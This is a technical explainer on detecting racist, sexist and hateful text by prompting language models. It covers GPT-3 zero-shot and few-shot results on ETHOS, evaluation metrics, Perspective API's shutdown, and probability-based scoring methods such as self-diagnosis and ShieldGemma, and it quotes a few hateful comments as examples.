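# Detecting racist and sexist text by asking a language model directly

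## What the method is and the terms needed to follow it

Hate speech detection means using a computer to decide whether a text attacks people for the group they belong to. The usual way to build a detector is to collect posts, pay people to label them as hateful or harmless, and train a program on the labeled posts. Since 2021 researchers have also tried the shortcut of asking a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, whether a text is racist, sexist or hateful.

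In *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3*, Chiu, Collins and Alexander (2021) gave GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, a text preceded by the question "Is the following text sexist? Answer yes or no." The text was a comment claiming that women are not men's equals and that "their place is the home and kitchen". GPT-3 returned "Yes." The researchers had not trained it for the task, and their question did not define sexism.

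The comment comes from *ETHOS* (Mollas, Chrysopoulou and colleagues, 2020), which gathered 998 comments from YouTube and Reddit and had about five crowd workers judge almost every one. For the 433 hateful comments, the workers also marked what the attack was about: gender, race, national origin, disability, religion or sexual orientation. They marked this one as gender, so GPT-3's answer counts as correct.

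### What the model does with the question

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. After "the cat in the", the token "hat" gets a higher probability than "computer". To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. At any temperature above zero, the same question can produce "Yes" on one run and "No" on the next.

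The prompt is the text a user gives the model. Here it is a direct question about a comment, and the detector's result is whether the model answers "Yes" or "No". A researcher can instead use the probabilities of those two answers as a score. The template is the part of the prompt that stays the same when the comment changes. In the template, the word "sexist" is the attribute description, and replacing it with "racist" makes a different detector.

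Chiu and colleagues thought this might work because GPT-3 could write hateful text. The vocabulary and sentence patterns of hateful text therefore had to be in some sense available to the model, and might also help it recognize such text.

The question about women and the kitchen was a zero-shot prompt, meaning that the model had not been trained for the task and the prompt contained no labelled examples. A few-shot prompt gives a handful of labelled comments before the new one, and the model continues the pattern by supplying the missing label. A one-shot prompt gives only one example. None of these prompts changes the model, so the examples don't affect the next prompt unless the user includes them again.

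A fine-tuned classifier, by contrast, is an existing model trained further on labelled texts, which permanently changes its internal numbers. Mollas and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, and it correctly labelled 80.4% of ETHOS comments when tested on comments it had not been trained on. Such a classifier can only make the distinctions in its labels, so one trained on labels for hate speech in general cannot identify sexism in particular without new labels.

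### Racist, sexist, hateful, offensive, toxic

Calling GPT-3's answer correct assumes that people agree on what the label means, but they disagree about what hate speech is. According to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, there is "no universal definition of hate speech under international human rights law". The UN's own working definition is broad, covering any communication that attacks or disparages people for who they are. In *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification*, Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025) attribute the disagreement to the different purposes that definitions serve. Laws follow national traditions, platforms keep their rules vague to allow themselves discretion, and academics fit the term to whatever they are studying. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) identified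 14 components in 20 definitions. Only four appear in nearly all of the definitions: a form of communication, a target, some harmful content, and a characteristic for which the target is attacked.

Much of the dispute is about who can be a target. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a suite of 3,728 short cases that test 29 separate abilities of a detector. It counts only abuse of protected groups as hateful, and defines those groups by age, disability, gender identity, race, religion and a few other characteristics, in line with British, American and European equality law. It therefore labels the case "Death to all capitalists" non-hateful, because capitalists are not a protected group. Bäumler and colleagues prefer a definition with an open list of groups because new targets emerge over time, and under that definition the label is at least open to dispute. A prompt that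 only asks whether a text is hateful doesn't specify which groups count.

The other labels differ in meaning from "hateful". "Racist" and "sexist" identify what the hostility is based on, but not how severe it is. "Offensive" covers swearing, rudeness and insults aimed at anybody. "I will hurt you" is abusive, but HateCheck labels it non-hateful because it doesn't refer to the victim's identity. "Toxic" is usually used as Google's subsidiary Jigsaw defined it for its scoring service, Perspective API. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition is based on a comment's effect on readers, so comments in a heated argument about parking could count as toxic.

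Researchers often arrange these labels as nested sets. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) places hate speech inside offensive language, as do Melis and colleagues. Sexism is hard to place in this nesting. In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) discuss the remark that "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". It contains no rude word and attacks nobody openly, yet most listeners will take it to imply that women are less qualified. Many people would call it sexist but hesitate to call it hate speech. To capture such implications, Sap and colleagues built the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which contains 44,671 social media posts annotated for offensiveness, the author's apparent intent, the group concerned and the stereotype implied. They count a post as offensive if it could offend anyone, a broader definition than other datasets use.

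Annotators disagree even when they have written definitions. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had three crowd workers label each of 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab as hate, offensive or normal. *CrowdCounter* (2024) reuses their definitions, in which hate means hatred or humiliation based on attributes such as race or religion, and offensive means insult by rude or vulgar language. The three workers each chose a different label for 919 posts. Overall agreement was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and Mathew and colleagues still described this as much higher than in other hate speech datasets.

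The labels that won the majority vote can also be unreliable. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier that disagreed with the HateXplain labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with a background in the field reviewed those 597 posts and found a labelling problem in 335, often at the border between offensive and hateful. If they were right, at least 17% of the test posts have a doubtful label, and the share could be higher because nobody rechecked the posts on which the label and classifier agreed. Some of a detector's apparent errors on HateXplain are therefore errors in the labels. HateCheck has much cleaner labels (its annotators' agreement was 0.93 on a similar scale, Fleiss' kappa), but Röttger and colleagues achieved this by writing cases with one clear answer and discarding those on which annotators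 split. A good result on HateCheck is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector handles borderline posts.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 comments, of which people have labelled 100 hateful and 900 harmless. The counts are invented.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |

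The 90 harmless comments that the detector flags are false positives, and the 20 hateful ones that it passes are false negatives. False positives can lead a platform to silence people who did nothing wrong, and false negatives leave abuse on the site.

- **Accuracy** is the share of all answers that are right: (80 + 810) / 1,000 = 89%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged comments that really are hateful: 80 / 170 = 47%.
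- **Recall** is the share of hateful comments that the detector catches: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either of them is low: 59%.
- **Macro-F1** is the plain average of the F1 for the hateful class and the F1 for the harmless class. The harmless class has a precision of 810 / 830 and a recall of 810 / 900, hence an F1 of 94%, and the average is 76%.
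- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the share of hateful comments caught and the share of harmless comments passed: (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%.

Accuracy is the easiest of these metrics to read, but also the most likely to mislead. A detector that never flags anything would have 90% accuracy on these comments, one point better than the detector in the table. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin toss, and its macro-F1 would be about 47%. HateCheck has the opposite imbalance, with 68.8% of its cases hateful. A program that answers "Yes" to every case gets 68.8% accuracy and an F1 of 82% on the hateful class, but its balanced accuracy is also 50%.

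Precision also depends on how common hate is in the material, so a figure from a test set is hard to apply to a platform. Sap and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 4% of online content is toxic. If the detector in the table read 1,000 comments, 40 of them hateful, with its two error rates unchanged, it would catch 32 of the hateful comments and wrongly flag 96 harmless ones. Precision would drop from 47% to 25%, while balanced accuracy would stay at 85%.

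### Why ask instead of training

The method's most obvious attraction is that it needs labelled data only to check the results. Melis and colleagues describe zero-shot prompting as a way to "just ask" that is common among social scientists who lack the equipment for fine-tuning. Labelling is slow as well as expensive. For HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues tried out 621 workers, kept 253, and then collected three judgements on each of the 20,148 posts.

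For platforms, the larger attraction may be that the policy is written in the prompt, in ordinary language. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes moderation systems that work from written definitions. Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model, has a category for content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". ShieldGemma, from Google, takes a policy and a text and returns the probability that the text breaks the policy. Both models are fine-tuned but still read their rules each time they are used, so the line between prompting and fine-tuning is less sharp than it was in 2021. If a forum wanted its rules to cover caste, which Twitter's 2021 policy named but HateCheck's list of protected characteristics leaves out, a moderator could add the word to the prompt, whereas a conventional fine-tuned classifier would need new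 labelled examples and another round of training.

Editing the sentence is easy, but the verdicts may not change to match. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, also worry about record-keeping, because whoever writes the prompt now chooses the definition of hate, and people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

### Perspective API and its closure

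Perspective API, the service in that title, was for years the field's default tool. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and let publishers and researchers use it for free. A client sends a comment in any of 18 languages and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, along with scores for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. The client chooses a threshold, often 0.7, and flags comments that score above it. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied it. It served as a baseline for other detectors in 83 of them and was used to score the output of language models in 61.

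Perspective API was a poor standard of comparison in some respects. Jigsaw scaled its scores to an artificial mix of half toxic and half harmless text, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object or that 80% of such comments are toxic. Many studies also treat the toxicity score as a measure of hate speech, which is not the same as toxicity. Worse for anyone comparing results over time, Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text openings for testing language models, the number of prompts that counted as toxic fell by 49% and a published ranking of 37 language models changed order. Still, Perspective API did better on real-world posts than the academic hate speech models, though it performed poorly in absolute terms.

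The service will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw is handling requests for access or larger quotas only until February 2026, and it offers no direct help with migration. It attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

Language models are replacing Perspective API. Chance and Chang list Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, OpenAI's Omni-Moderation and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard among the likely successors. According to the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, customers of the forum software Discourse already rely on a language-model feature that each community can adapt to its own rules. Researchers who want to compare new detectors with Perspective API will have to use saved scores, such as those Hartmann and colleagues have published for 5.9 million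 pieces of text from 77 datasets.

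## The first test: asking GPT-3 whether comments are racist or sexist

GPT-3's correct answer about women and the kitchen was one of thousands that Chiu and colleagues collected. They published several versions of the results between 2021 and March 2022, and the figures changed considerably. The final version, dated 24 March 2022, has the most thorough zero-shot test. A version dated 16 March has a simpler form of the same experiment.

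### The comments and the prompt

The researchers began with the ETHOS comments that crowd workers had labelled hateful. They kept those that at least half of the workers had marked as attacks based on race or gender, which left 76 race-based and 84 gender-based comments. From these they took 60 of each kind, called them "racist" and "sexist", and added 120 comments drawn at random from the non-hateful part of ETHOS. They set aside half of the 240 comments as examples for other prompts. The zero-shot test used the other half, which contained 30 racist, 30 sexist and 60 non-hateful comments.

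These comments were harder to classify than those a platform would see on an average day. Mollas and colleagues took their Reddit comments from forums such as TheRedPill, known for misogyny, and RoastMe, where people ask strangers to insult them. They also mostly picked comments that an existing classifier had scored between 0.4 and 0.6, too close to the middle to classify clearly. The "harmless" class therefore includes many rude comments, such as "You look like you kill bees for fun".

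The zero-shot prompt contained the question quoted earlier, with either "sexist" or "racist", followed by the comment in quotation marks and the word "Answer:", from which GPT-3 continued. Chiu and colleagues asked the racism question about the 30 racist comments and 30 of the harmless ones, and the sexism question about the 30 sexist comments and the other 30 harmless ones. In the final version, they set the temperature to 0.3, so that answers could vary, and repeated the question 100 times for each comment.

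### Zero-shot results

| | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the following text racist?" | 58% | 59% | 58% | 43% |
| "Is the following text sexist?" | 55% | 79% | 63% | 69% |
| A program that always answers "yes" | 50% | 100% | 67% | 100% |

The last column and the bottom row follow from simple arithmetic. When half the comments are hateful, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful comments flagged and the share of harmless comments passed. For sexism, an accuracy of 55% and a recall of 79% mean that GPT-3 passed only 2 × 55 − 79 = 31% of the harmless comments and flagged the other 69%. The counts in the paper's appendix give the same figure, with "sexist" as the answer for 2,072 of 2,995 harmless comments. Precision was therefore about 53%, so only slightly more than half of the comments that GPT-3 called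 sexist were labelled sexist.

The program that always answers "yes" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 67%. GPT-3 scored lower on both questions, even though the program is useless as a detector. Accuracy is a fairer measure here, because F1 ignores harmless comments correctly passed and so, on a balanced set, favors detectors that often answer "yes". GPT-3's accuracy was five to eight points better than a coin toss. The fine-tuned DistilBERT mentioned earlier reached about 80% on ETHOS, though its task was to separate hateful comments from the rest, not to recognize sexism or racism in particular.

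One of the published figures is wrong. For the two questions together, the final version gives a precision of 55%, a recall of 69% and an F1 of 70%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it can't be higher than both, and the harmonic mean of these two is about 61%. The 16 March version has a similar error in the same place, with an F1 of 81% where its precision and recall give 70%.

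Chiu and colleagues consider high recall the more important quality in a hate speech detector. By that standard the sexism question did fairly well, but high recall is easy to achieve if false positives don't count. In the 16 March version, where the temperature was zero, GPT-3 caught all 30 sexist comments but also flagged 26 of the 30 harmless ones, which is close to the result for the program in the bottom row of the table.

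### Prompts with examples

The researchers then added labelled comments to the prompt. The one-shot prompt began with a statement that a quoted text is sexist (or racist), followed by the same yes-or-no question about a new comment. This did not help. In the 16 March version, GPT-3 judged 75 of 120 comments correctly without an example and 73 with one.

GPT-3 did somewhat better when the prompt included three labeled examples. The prompt listed two sexist comments and one harmless comment, each followed by its label, then the new comment and a colon. It didn't include a question, and GPT-3 supplied the missing label. It got 83 of the 120 comments right. The gain came entirely from harmless comments. False positives fell from 37 of 60 in the zero-shot test to 18, but GPT-3 also caught fewer hateful comments, down from 52 of 60 to 41. The examples seem to have made GPT-3 less likely to flag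 any comment, more than they taught it to recognize sexism or racism.

The paper's best results came from mixed-category prompts. Each prompt contained one sexist, one racist and one harmless comment, labelled "sexist", "racist" and "neither", and the model had to choose one of these labels for a new comment. Because the choice of examples might matter, the researchers made ten sets of three and tested 240 comments with each, which gave 2,400 answers. They then repeated the test with an instruction at the top of the prompt: "Classify the following texts into 'racist', 'sexist' or 'neither'."

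| Mixed-category prompt | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Racist comments caught | 94% | 83% |
| Harmless comments called racist | 22% | 14% |
| Accuracy for racism | 83% | 85% |
| Sexist comments caught | 79% | 50% |
| Harmless comments called sexist | 13% | 4% |
| Accuracy for sexism | 85% | 80% |

Part of the rise in average accuracy, from 58% and 55% to 83% and 85%, comes from a change in the mix of comments. The accuracy for sexism covers 60 sexist and 120 harmless comments for each example set, so a program that never flagged anything would score 67%, not 50%. It leaves out the 60 racist comments, so calling a racist comment sexist didn't lower GPT-3's score. Balanced accuracy corrects for the mix but not for this omission. Without the instruction, it is 86% for racism and 83% for sexism, which is still a large improvement over the direct question.

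The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the difference in results because the mixed prompts differ from the zero-shot prompt in several ways at once. They include examples, offer a third label, and have the model complete a list with a label instead of answering a question.

The instruction, a single sentence that didn't explain what sexism is, was meant to keep GPT-3 to the three permitted labels. Without it, the model had produced 143 different answers, among them "transphobic". With it, the share of answers that exactly matched the right label rose from 65% to 71%, but recall on sexist comments fell from 79% to 50%. Over all ten example sets, GPT-3 correctly labelled 1,037 of 1,200 racist and sexist comments without the instruction and only 801 with it. The rise in exact matches must therefore have come mostly or wholly from the harmless comments, which make up half of the material.

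The choice of examples mattered even more. With the instruction in place, recall on sexist comments ranged from 14 of 60 with one example set to 50 of 60 with another. The example labelled sexist was a garbled insult aimed at men in the set with the worst recall, and a comment saying that raping women should be legal in the set with the best. The clearer example of hostility towards women may have helped, since most of the sexist comments contained such hostility, but the other two examples also differed between the sets, and the set with the best recall for sexism also made GPT-3 call 42 of 120 harmless comments racist, against 3 of 120 for the set with the worst. Chiu and colleagues suggest that deliberately chosen examples might do better than theirs, which were the first ten comments in each category.

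### Misspellings and identity terms

People often disguise offending words to get past a filter. To test whether this would work on GPT-3, the researchers replaced slurs, swear words and a few violent verbs in the comments with misspelled or censored forms, such as "k1ll" or "k-ll" for "kill", and asked the zero-shot question again. In the final version, six of 61 verdicts changed.

That is about one in ten, so GPT-3 was only partly robust to the edits. The test also lacks a comparison with repeated runs on unedited comments, and at any temperature above zero some verdicts will change without any edit. The 16 March version is more informative because its temperature of zero removes most of that random variation. It lists nine edited racist comments for which the verdict differed from the original. Six went from "yes" to "no", as someone evading a filter would hope. The other three went from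 "no" to "yes". In one case, GPT-3 did not flag a call to kill people whom the writer compared to monkeys, but flagged the same call once "kill" had become "k-ll". If disguised words only hid the hate from the model, all the changes would be from "yes" to "no". The verdicts on these comments may just have been close to the border, so that almost any edit could change them.

The mixed-category answers also included a different kind of error. GPT-3 labelled the phrase "Civil rights movement for transgendered people" as transphobic, although it expresses no hostility. Chiu and colleagues suspected that the model reacted to identity terms, the words that name a group, and ignored the words around them. Their other example is a comment about the children of Asian and white parents, but the 16 March version describes it inconsistently. The text says that its true label is "neither" and that GPT-3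 called it racist, while the printed example gives "racist" as the true label and "sexist" as GPT-3's answer. The suspicion was reasonable but had little evidence behind it. Researchers have since tested later models for this error much more systematically. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), for example, uses 421 HateCheck templates that are identical except for which of seven groups they name.

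### How far the results can be trusted

The zero-shot figures for each question rest on 60 comments. Asking GPT-3 about each comment 100 times shows how steady its answers are, but barely reduces the uncertainty about how it would do on other comments. For an accuracy measured on 60 comments, the usual margin of error is up to 13 percentage points either way. By that measure, neither 58% nor 55% is clearly different from chance, and the three-point gap between racism and sexism is too small to show a real difference.

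The labels also don't quite match the question GPT-3 had to answer, which was "Is this sexist?" The ETHOS workers were labelling hate speech, so a comment that is sexist but not hateful counts as harmless. Some of the 2,072 false positives may therefore be defensible answers to the question as worded. This probably doesn't explain most of them, because more than two thirds of GPT-3's answers about 30 randomly drawn non-hateful comments were false positives, but someone would have to reread those comments to find out how many it does explain.

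The reported accuracies differ between versions of the paper. The abstract of the 16 March version gives 57% to 68% for zero-shot and one-shot prompts and up to 88% for few-shot prompts. In the final version, the zero-shot accuracy for racism is 58%, ten points lower than in March, and the best few-shot average is 85%. The discussion section of the 16 March version also gives a range of 48.3% to 69.2%, although no accuracy in its tables is as low as 48.3%. This range looks like a leftover from an even earlier draft. Anyone who cites the paper for "GPT-3's accuracy" therefore needs to specify the version. Although the model and the comments were nominally the same, changing the temperature and the number of runs shifted the result by as much as the differences that the paper sets out to interpret.

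Two other groups soon reused the test on models of similar size. *OPT* (2022) introduced Meta's language model OPT-175B and compared it with Davinci, the largest public version of GPT-3. *GLM-130B* (2022) used almost the same prompts and added a model trained on English and Chinese to the comparison.

| F1 | GPT-3 Davinci | OPT-175B | GLM-130B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| One-shot | 62% | 71% | 79% |
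| Few-shot, two labels | 35% | 76% | 80% |
| Few-shot, three labels | 67% | 81% | 86% |

In the zero-shot row, all three models score within a few points of 67%, the F1 a program would get by always answering "yes" on a balanced set, and OPT-175B scores exactly that. The direct question evidently works poorly for other models as well as GPT-3. A single example helped OPT-175B and GLM-130B but not GPT-3. *OPT* offers two guesses about OPT-175B's lead over GPT-3: OpenAI may have added safety controls to the public service, and OPT-175B was trained on many unmoderated social media discussions. GPT-3's score of 35% is odd in any case, because the counts in the 16 March version of Chiu and colleagues' paper give an F1 of 69%, twice as high, for their two-label few-shot prompt, which was supposed to be the same test.

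*OPT* also reports a limitation that probably explains why the direct question worked so badly in 2021 and 2022. Its model handled "point-blank interrogatives" poorly, tending to write a dialogue that began with the question instead of answering it. These models had learned to continue text, and the obvious way to continue a list of labelled comments is to add the next label. Later models have been trained to follow instructions, and researchers still use the direct question. *PersonaHate* (2026) opens its prompt with "Is the following text hate speech?", adds a one-sentence definition, and gets 82.6% accuracy by flagging a text when at least four of six models answer "yes".

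## Turning a yes-or-no answer into a score

Chiu and colleagues used only the word that GPT-3 wrote, so a "Yes" that the model was almost certain to write counted the same as one that was only slightly more likely than "No". If the detector flagged too many harmless comments, the only remedy was to change the prompt. A detector can instead use the probabilities from which the word is picked. These give each comment a score, so a moderator can sort comments from most to least suspect and choose the score at which the detector flags them.

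### Self-diagnosis

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, turned the direct question into a score of this kind. They called the method self-diagnosis because they wanted to know whether a language model can recognize undesirable properties in its own output, though they also use the name when one model judges another's text. Their template puts the text in quotation marks, adds the line "Question: Does the above text contain a threat?" and ends with "Answer:". In this example, "a threat" is the attribute description.

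Of all the probabilities that the model computes for the next token, the software looks up those of "Yes" and "No" and ignores the rest:

score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" has a probability of 0.02. The score is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 0.75. The remaining 0.92 belongs to tokens that could have started some other reply, such as "The" or "I". The score ignores these tokens, which was useful with the models of 2021 because they often failed to answer a direct question.

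The formula also discards how likely the model is to answer yes or no at all. Probabilities of 0.60 for yes and 0.20 for no give a score of 0.75, and so do 0.06 and 0.02, although the model is ten times as likely to answer the question in the first case.

### Moving the threshold

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags a text whenever "Yes" is more probable than "No", but 0.5 is not necessarily the right threshold. In an invented example, four hateful comments score 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.40, and four harmless ones score 0.80, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10.

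| Threshold | Hateful comments caught | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.7 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removes a false positive without missing any more hateful comments. Raising it to 0.9 removes the last false positive but misses two more hateful comments. A forum where moderators review every flagged comment might choose 0.2, while one that deletes comments automatically might choose 0.9.

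Researchers often evaluate the scores without choosing a threshold by computing the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Here the hateful comment scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### How well the scores matched Perspective API

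Schick and colleagues tested self-diagnosis on sentences from RealToxicityPrompts generated by GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3. They tested for six attributes that Perspective API scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and identity attacks. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 sentences that scored highest and the 10,000 that scored lowest. They counted a sentence as having the attribute if Perspective API gave it a probability above 50%.

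They tested the question on four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and on two sizes of T5, a Google model trained to fill gaps in text. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on any attribute. The largest, GPT2-XL, reached an average accuracy of 72.7%, and the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, reached 87.3%. The correlation between the models' scores and Perspective API's was 0.51 for GPT2-XL and 0.74 for the largest T5, where 1 means that the two scores rise together in a straight line and 0 means no linear relation.

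These accuracies are much higher than the 55% and 58% that GPT-3, a far larger model, got on ETHOS with the direct question. The choice of texts probably explains much of the gap. ETHOS consists mostly of borderline comments, whereas Schick and colleagues used only texts from the two ends of a ranking.

They also used 2,000 labelled examples to set the threshold, so the accuracy is not strictly zero-shot, even though the prompt contained no examples. Adjusting the threshold can make a large difference. If a model leans towards "Yes" whatever the text, harmless sentences might score about 0.7 and toxic ones about 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would then flag everything, while 0.8 would separate the two almost perfectly. Perspective API supplied the labels for these six attributes, but someone who wants to detect caste insults would have to label comments by hand to choose a threshold. The correlations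 don't have this problem, because they involve no threshold.

A more serious limit is that the comparison measures agreement with Perspective API, not with people. Schick and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Perspective API's toxicity scores correlate at only 0.65 with human judgements on a small sample. GPT2-XL's toxicity scores correlated at 0.64 with Perspective API's. These two correlations barely constrain the correlation between GPT2-XL's scores and human judgements, which could be anywhere from −0.17 to nearly 1 if all three sets of scores came from the same texts.

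The paper has some direct evidence of how far the labels were off. The researchers had three crowd workers judge each of 100 texts from ordinary GPT2-XL as part of evaluating self-debiasing, their method for making a model's own writing less toxic. The workers judged 39% of the texts to be toxic, while Perspective API labelled 69% toxic. Averaged over all six attributes, the figures were 25% and 44%. A model that matched Perspective API perfectly would therefore flag far more texts than these readers would.

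The experiment also never used the words "racist" or "sexist". The nearest attribute was identity attack, which the prompt described as "negative or hateful language targeting someone because of their identity". The researchers found that changing the template can shift the scores.

### Asking the question in reverse

The direct question asks for the probability of a label given a text. Wang and Chang (2022), in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, turned this around and asked how probable the text is given a label, an approach known as generative classification. They wrote a pair of instructions, "Write a text that contains" some toxic attribute and "Write a text that doesn't contain" it. The model doesn't write anything in response. The software places the existing text after each instruction and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns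 to its tokens, one after another:

s(instruction) = Σ log p(token | instruction and all earlier tokens)

score = e^s(toxic) / (e^s(toxic) + e^s(non-toxic))

Suppose a text has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3 after the toxic instruction and 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 after the non-toxic one. Multiplying each set gives 0.0006 and 0.0002, and the score is again 0.75. If the score is above 0.5, the text counts as toxic.

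Wang and Chang thought this would give the model more chances to tell toxic from harmless text, since every word contributes, not just a single "Yes" or "No". It also resembles GPT-2's training task, predicting text. They tested the idea with GPT-2-large on three sets of social media posts: the Social Bias Inference Corpus, HateXplain, and a set they call Civility, whose offensiveness labels come from a 2019 research competition.

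| Macro-F1 | Social Bias Inference Corpus | HateXplain | Civility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Reverse method | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Reverse method with sample posts | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| List of offensive words | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On its own, the reverse method beat the direct question only on HateXplain. It beat the direct question on all three datasets when its prompt also included a few unlabelled posts from the same source, to show the model what kind of text to expect. But the comparison is uneven because the direct question got no sample posts. Wang and Chang also chose the best-performing wording for each dataset, which somewhat inflates all the prompt results. Even so, none is far above guessing, and on Civility the word list beat every prompt. Wang and Chang's explanation is that the posts in Civility were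 found using keywords.

Wang and Chang found that larger versions of GPT-2 did better with the reverse method but showed no clear improvement with the direct question. Schick and colleagues, however, found that size had a strong effect. The threshold may explain some of the difference. Wang and Chang's direct question counted a text as toxic if "Yes" was more probable than "No", which did not correct for any general tendency to favour one word.

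The reverse score is also a poor guide to how likely a text is to be toxic. Small differences in token probability multiply over a long text, so if each of 30 tokens is just 10% more probable after the toxic instruction, the score is 0.95. The formula also treats toxic and harmless texts as equally common. If only 4% of comments are toxic, a score of 0.75 corresponds to a probability of 11% under Bayes' rule.

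In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a moderation model on the same principle. Their LLaDA-Guard hides some words of a text and compares how well it restores them when the prompt labels the text "safe" and when the label is "unsafe". They fine-tuned it on 40,000 examples, so it isn't a zero-shot detector. Its average F1 of 84.9% was almost the same as the 84.8% of WildGuard, the best of the models they tested that predict the label directly.

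### The yes-probability in ShieldGemma

The direct version is the one that went into common use. ShieldGemma's prompt asks whether a text violates a written rule, such as one against hate speech, and requires an answer beginning with "Yes" or "No". According to *ShieldGemma* (2024), the score is then:

score = (p(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (p(Yes)^(1/T) + p(No)^(1/T) + 2α)

With T = 1 and α = 0, the settings behind the paper's published results, this is the self-diagnosis formula. Raising either setting can move the score closer to 0.5. Raising T, a temperature, to 2 lowers the score for the earlier example of 0.06 and 0.02 from 0.75 to 0.63. Raising α to 0.05 instead lowers it to 0.61, but lowers the score for 0.60 and 0.20 only to 0.72. Raising α therefore restores some of the information that the simpler formula loses, because it moves the score further toward 0.5 when the model gives little probability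 to either word.

ShieldGemma differs from self-diagnosis mainly in its training. Google fine-tuned it on 10,500 mostly synthetic examples. The team chose texts for human raters to label using scores from an earlier Gemma model, favouring texts that scored near 0.5 because those labels would improve the new model most. They also took scores from GPT-4 in the same way, using the probability of its first token, without fine-tuning it. On the team's own test prompts, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 81.0%, against 82.8% for the middle-sized ShieldGemma. The gap is small given that the test set came from the same process as ShieldGemma's training data.

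Those F1 figures use the best threshold for each model, which a moderator could only find with labelled data. In practice people often use 0.5, as Chance and Chang did in their audit. Lek and colleagues' results suggest how poorly a model can do at that threshold. They measured how well models ranked unsafe chatbot responses above safe ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. The smallest ShieldGemma scored 91% and the middle-sized one 88%. At a threshold of 0.5, however, their F1 scores were 26% and 63% respectively. The smallest model probably scored unsafe responses too low to reach 0.5, since it also flagged very few harmless prompts in another test.

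### When a service hides the probabilities

Many commercial services return only the generated text. Users can still get a score by asking the same question many times at a temperature above zero and counting the answers. If 75 of 100 answers are "Yes", the score is 0.75. Chiu and colleagues' 100 runs per comment could have given such scores. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses repeated sampling to estimate how human annotators would split over whether a post is hate speech.

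Sampling takes many runs to give a precise estimate. If the true share of "Yes" is 75%, ten runs will usually give between six and nine "Yes" answers. The result also depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the share of "Yes" among yes-or-no answers approaches the self-diagnosis score with more runs, but lower temperatures inflate the share of the more likely answer. At Chiu and colleagues' setting of 0.3, odds of 3 to 1 become 39 to 1, so a score of 0.75 would produce about 97% "Yes". At a temperature of zero, the answers barely vary, so repeating the question is pointless unless the researcher also changes the prompt.

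A single request is enough if the model states its confidence along with its answer, as in "Yes, 80%". The figure normally refers to the answer, so "No, 90%" means a hate score of 0.10. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses stated confidence from GPT-5.4-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to find comments that people are likely to disagree about, and compares this with other methods, including taking ten samples per comment. Stated confidence is itself generated text, and it may not match the model's internal probabilities.

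### Whether a score of 0.8 means 80%

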